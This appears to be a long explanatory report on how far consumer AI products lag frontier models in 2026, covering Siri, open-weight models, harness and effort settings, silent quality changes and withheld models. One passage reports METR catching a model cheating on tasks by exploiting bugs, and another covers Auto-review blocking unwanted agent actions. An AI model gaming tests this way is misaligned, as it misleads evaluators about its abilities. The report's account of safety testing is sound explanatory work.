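An assistant that searches data on the phone may still need a connection. SlashGear's tester tried the beta in a place with poor Wi-Fi and a weak phone signal. Setting reminders worked, but anything more complex failed or took very long, even when the information was already on the phone. The tester concluded that Siri needs the servers to decide how to approach a request. This was an early beta, but the explanation makes sense because planning several steps across apps is harder than searching an index.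 Users could easily blame the AI for a failure caused by the connection.

Like chatbot companies, Apple also limits how much people can use its server models. Siri AI and other features that rely on them have daily limits, which can change with demand and the complexity of the request. The price of the phone doesn't include unlimited use of these features, and Apple plans to sell expanded access later.

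### Who gets the new Siri

Many people with up-to-date software still don't have the new assistant. This table combines the lists from Apple (2026) and TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* (2026), which predate the iPhone 18 Pro.

| iPhone | What iOS 27 includes |
|---|---|
| iPhone 11 to iPhone 15, including 15 Plus | No Siri AI |
| iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models, iPhone 17 | Siri AI |
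| iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max | Siri AI with expressive voices and better dictation |

The last two rows differ mainly in memory because the larger model on the phone needs 12 gigabytes, according to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026). TechCabal attributes the limits of the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus to their chip.

Access also depends on location and language. Apple released Siri AI in September without support for iPhones or iPads in the European Union, though Mac owners there could use it. In China, Apple was still working through regulatory requirements. Siri AI launched in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October.

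The owner of an iPhone 15 in Paris can still open a chatbot app, which needs very little memory because the model runs on remote servers. With a subscription, the owner can therefore use a frontier model on a phone whose built-in assistant predates Siri AI.

### What Apple's tests found

Apple's own graders compared answers from the new models with answers from last year's. The last column is the percentage left after subtracting both preferences from 100%.

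| Test | Preferred the new model | Preferred the old one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

The server model improved more than the small one on the phone. Excluding ties, graders preferred the new server model's text to its predecessor's 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the new phone model. They also rated the new voices 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87 for the old ones.

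These are Apple's own evaluations rather than independent benchmarks, as The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* points out. They also compare the models only with earlier Apple products. If last year's model was far behind the frontier, the new one could win most comparisons and still be far behind, so the results can't be used to calculate a capability lag.

Overall satisfaction with text was only about 10% higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud, and its advantage in mathematics was 14%. The two models may be similar in capability, or most of the prompts may have been too easy to reveal a difference. If the prompts were too easy, many Siri users would rarely notice which server model had answered.

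### Siri from the 2024 promise to the 2026 release

Apple launched Siri in 2011. In June 2024 it showed a new version that would understand a user's messages, photos and apps. In the demonstration, Siri took a driver's licence number from a photograph and entered it in a form. Apple then delayed this version repeatedly. SlashGear reports that Apple paid $250 million to people who had bought iPhones to get it, and mentions rumours that the demonstration wasn't real.

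Mike Rockwell, who took charge of Siri during the delay, said Apple tore the assistant "to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple announced the rebuilt Siri in June 2026 and released it as a beta on 14 September. SlashGear's tester found that it effectively matched the 2024 demonstration, including the driver's licence task, but made many errors. Engadget found it practical but plain, and judged that Apple had largely caught up with its rivals.

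For two years, hundreds of millions of people had an assistant that often answered a question with a list of web links. The best models improved greatly over the same period, though people who judged AI by Siri could easily have concluded that it had stalled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the same month as Apple's demonstration, scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5, the best public model in July 2026, scores 162.5. Siri's failures in early 2026 were therefore almost no evidence of what the best AI of the time could do.

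An assistant that acts on private data has to choose the right app, find the right message and avoid sending it to the wrong person, and Apple needed this to work on phones with little memory. In 2024 the models may not have been reliable enough, though that explanation for Apple's delay became less convincing as other companies' models improved. Because Apple changed both the models and the architecture, we can't tell from its eventual success which of them had caused the delay.

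The new Siri couldn't give SlashGear's tester useful answers about past conversations with friends and family, because most of those chats weren't in Apple's Messages app. A stronger model wouldn't have helped without access to the text.

Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, describes Apple's models as "vastly behind" the frontier on benchmarks. The evidence is thin, since Viticci links only to a Reddit post about one score. But Viticci also says Siri AI couldn't replace ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. Viticci still praises the assistant for being built into the phone, having access to the user's personal context and being able to act inside apps. For finding a hotel booking in an old email, those advantages may matter more than a large difference in capability.

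### How far behind a home computer is

A gaming computer can run much larger models than a phone. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated what would fit on a single graphics card:

memory used = weights + KV cache + overhead

The estimate assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 gibibytes (a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte) for the cache that holds a context of 8,000 tokens, and 2 gibibytes for overhead. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 22.4 gibibytes of memory, enough for about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 29.8, enough for about 40 billion. But if a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 15 gibibytes, and the RTX 5090 has room for only about 25 billion parameters.

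Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models of these sizes with the frontier. On average, they had reached its level after 6 to 12 months, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 |

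A version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a frontier model in December 2024, had scored 52. Someone with a graphics card costing less than $2,500 could match o1's score at home less than eight months later.

More recent scores suggest a somewhat longer lag. In data from Epoch AI, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9 on the ECI. That is 11.8 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, or ten months of progress at the usual rate. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April, was 14 to 16 months behind. The six-month figure may no longer hold, though two models on a different measure don't prove that home computers are falling further behind.

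### Why small models can look better on tests than in use

In the 2025 comparison, the lag was longest when measured by users' votes rather than by a fixed set of questions. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the lag on benchmarks. The voting result fits this warning, although votes also reflect style and other qualities people like in an answer.

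Small models can also store fewer facts. Hunyuan-4B, released by the Chinese company Tencent in August 2025, has 4.2 billion parameters and would take up about 2 gigabytes on a phone. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, close to the 50% scored by Claude 2.1, released in November 2023. It was therefore about 9 months behind on GPQA Diamond and 20 months behind on MMLU-Pro.

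Part of that difference may be noise, because the scores come from several sources and some developers report their own. But it still suggests that a phone-sized model's best result can be misleading. A model can learn to work through science questions step by step and still lack the everyday knowledge people expect from an assistant.

### Open-weight models of any size

Open-weight models come closer to the frontier when their size isn't limited. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. An earlier analysis, covering 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

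The two figures for 2026, eight points and four months, seem to conflict with the usual pace of progress. At 14 points a year, eight points should take about seven months.

But the frontier hadn't sped up that much. In the same data, GPT-5 scores 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 in April 2026, a rise of about 13 points a year. The mismatch comes mainly from how Epoch AI measured the lag. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores to see how much each might vary by chance. If an open model beat an older frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up, so an open model could "match" a closed one that was probably a little better. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, which implies a rise of 16 points a year, closer to the 13 in the data.

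Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was the strongest open-weight model in the data, with a score of 151.6. It still scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), a closed model released five months earlier.

Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train for. The comparison also leaves out models that the leading companies haven't released.

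Some models that are free to download are too large to run at home. At 0.54 bytes each, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 540 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 17 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who use such a model do so through a company that runs it. For someone with one gaming card, the lag of the 30-billion-parameter models matters more than the four-month average.

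### How the memory shortage affects devices

Data centres and phones compete for memory. According to TrendForce, manufacturers are moving capacity to the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips, which leaves less for phones. The price of a 12-gigabyte phone memory module rose from $30 in early 2025 to around $70 in early 2026. TrendForce projected that memory for the 256-gigabyte version of Apple's Pro phone would cost nearly five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year before.

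An extra $40 is about 3% of the $1,199 starting price of an iPhone 18 Pro, but 20% of the price of a $200 phone. The shortage therefore makes it hardest to add memory to cheap phones, the ones that most need it to run a better model.

Apple's method of keeping most of a model in flash storage becomes more valuable when working memory is expensive, though Apple still requires 12 gigabytes of working memory to use it. Makers of cheaper phones can instead send requests to a server, which reduces the memory each phone needs, but they then have to pay for inference. Their customers would be limited to the models those companies can afford to offer for free.

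## How thinking time, tools and settings change what a model can do

A phone's built-in assistant and a paid chatbot give different answers partly because they run different models. But the same model can also perform far better in one product than in another, depending on how long it can reason, which tools it has and how much of its earlier work it retains. Evaluators measure these effects by testing the same model with different settings.

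### Reasoning effort

More reasoning usually gives better answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports how OpenAI's strongest model of September 2026 scored at five effort levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which tests office work, programming, science and general knowledge.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Wait before the answer starts |
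|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 seconds |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 seconds |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 seconds |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 seconds |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 seconds |

Moving from low to medium effort added nine points and used less than twice as many tokens, while moving from medium to max added only five more and used three times as many. By comparison, in September Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra just six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the index, with both at maximum effort. Someone who runs a new model at low effort may therefore lose more than they gained by upgrading.

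Beyond some point, extra effort stops helping. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's model scored 38 at low effort, rose to 43, 47 and 50 as effort increased, then slipped to 49 at max. The final drop is probably noise. On an older version of the index, the same model scored 66 at max and 65 at xhigh, though max cost $1.04 more per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Extra effort also doesn't help on problems the model can already solve. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reports that another Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the oldest test at both high and max effort. On the harder second test, max effort raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

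### Tools

A model that does long arithmetic by predicting tokens sometimes makes mistakes. If it can run code, it can get an exact result by writing a short program. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model correctly answered 88.9% of the questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, without tools, and 98.4% when it could run Python, which removed about six of every seven errors. Search gives a model information about events after its training data ends, which for GPT-6 Astra is April 2026.

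Strong models also build their own tools. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the puzzle tests, puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Astra could execute code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

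More tools aren't always better. During 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, connected more and more outside tools to it. After running evaluations, Tibo still recommended minimal set-ups and short, focused conversations (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025).

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 also provided the clearest recent comparison of harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the test's semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The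 harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

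ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, at six effort levels. The table shows scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Reasoning kept, with compaction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
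| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

Astra did better with its memory intact and no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness. With OpenAI's settings, more effort also made the runs cheaper, probably because Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned before moving.

In the standard harness, the model scored half as much with low reasoning effort as with no reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to put its thoughts in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of those thoughts may go into the private reasoning, which the harness discards.

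The harness usually matters less than it does in a game that a player must learn by experience, which depends unusually heavily on memory. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for Astra in its general index and 56% when the model ran inside Codex. OpenAI's figure was 57.9%. But even differences of a few points can change a ranking. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Astra, 72% to 68%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has Astra ahead, 74.1% to 72.7%. Artificial Analysis and OpenAI may have used different versions of the test.

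ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. The standard one runs all companies' models under the same conditions, while the other lets each model use the features its developer designed for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, conceded to The Decoder that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but he considers this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

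### Repeated attempts

A harness can also let a model try a task several times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In SRE-Bench, a model must work out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four. The actual figure is lower because some tasks are harder for Sol than others, and it fails some of them every time. Three more attempts solved only about 29% of the tasks that Sol had failed at first. For GPT-6 Astra, which went from 88.0% to 99.2%, they solved about 93%. Repeated attempts mostly correct occasional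 mistakes, so they help most with tasks the model is already capable of solving.

These scores count a task as solved if any of the four attempts worked. In practice, that helps only if someone can tell which answer is right. If nobody can, the harness can pick the most common answer. Over many attempts, this works if the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, but if the other 60% of attempts give the same wrong answer, the harness will almost certainly pick that one.

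### Context length and prompting

A model may accept a very long text and still use it poorly. In one OpenAI test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to return the reply to a particular one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less, from 100% to 96.3%.

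Compaction gets around the length limit but loses details. Tibo's team found that Codex did worse the more often a session had been compacted, partly because it was summarizing earlier summaries. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative in which Codex keeps notes as it works and can search earlier parts of the conversation.

The effect of wording is harder to predict. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming agent, to limit its remarks between steps to 25 words and its final replies to 100, unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says several weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction. By contrast, Tibo's team discovered that OpenAI's software was adding two stray line breaks to every Codex prompt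 and concluded that they made no difference.

### The elicitation gap

Evaluators call bringing out a model's abilities "elicitation". METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which test models for dangerous abilities, use "elicitation gap" to mean the difference between what a model does in a given test and what it could do with the best available prompts, tools and effort. Solving a problem in a poor set-up still shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may be due to the set-up. A score from an untuned test is therefore a lower bound on capability, as Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 turned out to be.

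Ruling out a danger in safety testing requires an upper bound on what a model can do, which no number of failed attempts can establish. Evaluators can only narrow the gap between the abilities they measure and those the model has. For example, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model's full reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness and a "railfree" version of the model alongside the final one.

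A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if its successes are genuine. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness, and succeeding by exploiting a bug is weak evidence of the ability the task was meant to measure. The answers may also have been in the model's training data. Weak elicitation can therefore lower a score while cheating and exposure to the answers raise it.

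Safety filters also complicate testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators struggled with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refused some requests outright when they used it through the developer interface. They could count each refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis used the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the combination of models that customers get, including any refusals.

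### Headline scores that users can't reproduce

Companies that announce a model want to show its best performance, and they may use settings that almost no customer has. In December 2024 OpenAI showed a preview of o3 that scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test by generating 1,024 samples per puzzle, which cost thousands of dollars per task. With six samples per puzzle it scored 75.7%. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different version and scored about 53% at medium effort. People who expected the product to score 87.5% were badly misled, though the preview did show that a machine could solve such puzzles.

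OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra is a milder example. Its results table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra's score comes from the harness with retained reasoning and compaction. The other two come from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. By that measure, the new model accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point rise over Sol, and the better harness for the other 37.

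OpenAI also reports the highest score from any effort level, so luck raises the result a little when several levels perform about equally well. Astra's reported 99.9% came at high effort, and it scored 98.6% at maximum effort. OpenAI says answers in ChatGPT may be slightly different because ChatGPT's system prompts and tools differ from those in the tests.

How much this matters depends on the user. For a developer, the difference between leaving Astra at medium effort and setting it to maximum is five points on the Intelligence Index. Free users can't select Astra at all, so the headline score describes something quite different from what they have.

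Even the highest-paying subscribers cannot reproduce some of the scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the model without the public product's safeguards. At launch, the public version refused to write even a demonstration of such an attack.

### When an app beats the bare model

Consumer products sometimes run a model under better conditions than a benchmark does. In July 2026, ChatGPT and Codex both kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, so a subscriber with a long task had a better set-up than the official ARC-AGI-3 test provided. OpenAI now recommends that anyone comparing models use the same settings as its products. This advice benefits OpenAI because those settings raise its scores, but they also bring the test closer to what customers experience.

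An app can also make a model safer to use. Codex has a feature called Auto-review, which can block an agent's action before it happens. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. With Auto-review, the share of cases with unwanted outcomes fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra.

For everyday questions, an app's main advantage is that it gives the model access to search, memory and files. This access can matter more than the model's strength, as with Siri's access to personal messages.

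### Changes without a new name

A provider can change any of these settings without renaming the model or telling users. Some changes are deliberate, such as OpenAI's cuts to reasoning time in January 2026, while others result from faults in the systems that run the model. The most detailed public account of such faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which covers August and early September of that year.

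The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company distributed requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

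A second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English replies. In the last step of choosing a token, the system should draw at random from the most likely candidates, but a third bug, in the software for Google's TPU chips, sometimes dropped the most likely one. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details such as how many requests the chips were handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

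Customers could get different quality from the same model depending on where they bought access. The first bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The second bug affected neither service.

Anthropic had a similar episode in spring 2026 with the products around its model. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It added notices saying that users could change the setting back, but most stayed on medium. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

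On 26 March Anthropic also tried to save computing power by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness imposes the same handicap. Users said Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and picked odd tools. The bug probably also used up their allowances faster, because each deletion invalidated the cached copy of the conversation. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

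None of these problems affected the developer interface, so a benchmark that called the model directly during those weeks would have shown nothing wrong, even though Claude Code users were right to complain.

Unannounced changes can also be improvements. Tibo's team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and removed it. An earlier update to how Codex edits files cut its token use by about 10% with no loss of quality.

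### Complaints and measured decline

Users noticed both of Anthropic's episodes before the company could confirm them. In 2025, its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the results were too noisy. In 2026, at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, but outsiders cannot check this directly.

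But complaints don't reliably show how large a decline is or what caused it. In autumn 2025, after growing reports that Codex had got worse, OpenAI assigned a team to investigate. Tibo reports that the team found no single large fault. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected under 0.25% of sessions. The more frequent compactions also contributed, and users' increasingly complicated set-ups may have too. OpenAI was investigating its own product, but it published the faults it found.

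The dispute over Claude in April 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a model's performance has declined. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Anthropic later said it had lowered the default effort, but only from March, which partly supports her conclusion. Others pointed to falling benchmark scores. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tasks, and found only small changes on the tasks they had in common.

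A proper check for a drop in accuracy requires asking the same questions again through the same product with the same settings. If a model gets about 70% right, two separate runs need roughly 1,900 questions each before a three-point drop stands out clearly from chance, though fewer are needed if both runs use identical questions. A user who gets three bad answers in one day can't tell whether the cause is a fault or bad luck. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would, on average, affect fewer than one question in a test of a hundred.

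## Models the public cannot use

No setting or subscription gives the public access to a model that its developer hasn't released. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model. Ordinary customers first got a model of the same class on 9 June. During those three and a half months, even the most expensive public product was less capable than the best existing model.

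### Why companies hold models back

Some of the delay is ordinary preparation. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for dangerous abilities. Staff may start using a model before its training is complete, so part of the delay is the time needed to finish the product.

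Cost can also limit a release. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's first public Mythos-class model, for which the company charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. Even so, the company expected to run short of capacity. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for it separately until it had enough chips.

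A company may delay releasing a model because it wants the chips, and a head start, for its own research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff used the new model extensively for research and engineering before its release. The public version passes some requests about building frontier language models to an older model, because Anthropic worries about speeding up competitors that have weaker safeguards. Staff can therefore use the new model for some AI development work that customers can't. This difference in access doesn't show that Anthropic delayed the release to protect its lead, and a delay also costs a company revenue.

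### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. A programme called Project Glasswing let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others use it to look for weaknesses in their own software, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

In tests, the model had found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about. It did this without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to use this ability before attackers could. The company notes that its formal safety policy didn't require the restriction.

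Others doubted that Mythos was so exceptional. One person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos could find more flaws from a simpler prompt, whereas earlier models needed detailed instructions. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had matched Mythos in outside tests of finding flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

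Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, or benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score.

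GPT-5.5 also came out in April, so by these figures the restricted model was roughly four months ahead of it at writing exploits. Because the intervals overlap, the true gap could be much smaller.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and an older model might also have found many of these flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this work probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

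### How Claude Fable 5 substitutes a weaker model

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners and Fable 5 to everyone else. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

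Anthropic's apps switch to a substitute model automatically and notify the user. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal unless they set up a substitute themselves, which is why evaluators had trouble scoring Fable 5.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varies widely between users. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biology student could pay for Fable 5 and spend much of the time using Opus 4.8. A novelist might never see the notice.

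The substitution makes little difference for general work. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as its substitute, scored only four points above Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The difference is larger for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of the tasks on a test that requires complete simulated attacks, while Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

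Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers also catch harmless requests. It accepted this to release the model sooner, which left biologists and security researchers with a weaker model. The model's September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, kept the two-version arrangement, though Anthropic loosened some limits on searching for vulnerabilities.

### How the US government delayed two releases

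Fable 5 had been public for three days when, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

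The government intervened more mildly in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Information first reported, citing two people, that Sam Altman had told staff the government wanted a limited release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) then named two White House offices behind the request, citing one source. OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June and said, in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The evidence for which offices were involved is weaker than the evidence for the request.

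Around 20 companies got the limited preview of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restriction covered all three sizes, including Luna, the small model that OpenAI later gave to free users. OpenAI released the models broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

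OpenAI said its cooperation was voluntary, whereas Anthropic had received an order. Fortune (2026) also reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June for a framework in which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. If companies routinely waited the full 30 days, the public would be another month behind.

### What unreleased systems achieved in 2026

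Several notable scientific results of 2026 came from systems that ordinary customers couldn't use. In each case the model may have been stronger than any on sale, or the developer may have used far more computing than a customer would buy. Releasing the model would let customers use it, but they still wouldn't buy as much computing as the developer may have used.

In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Human experts had examined HAWK for more than two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found the attack using several agents working together, one of which had first rejected the idea as infeasible. The researcher in charge wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. The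 work took 60 hours and cost an estimated $100,000 in usage charges, according to Willison (2026).

Many companies and universities could pay $100,000, so access to the model was probably the larger barrier. To measure how much the model itself contributed, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and harness.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a non-public Anthropic model. The proof means that a quantum computer can't answer most yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the startup had a complete proof on the third day of the model's run. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies the model as Fable 5.2, which customers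 could buy later in November.

The startup's advantage in access was therefore brief. But it also had its own research system, so a customer who buys Fable 5.2 gets the same model without that system. The startup reached the final proof after the first run, by running the system on related problems and improving the result twice.

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography from Claude models it still hadn't released. Lattice cryptography protects data using mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematics behind two US encryption standards. It beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant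 encryption* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 researchers agreed the attack is nowhere near practical.

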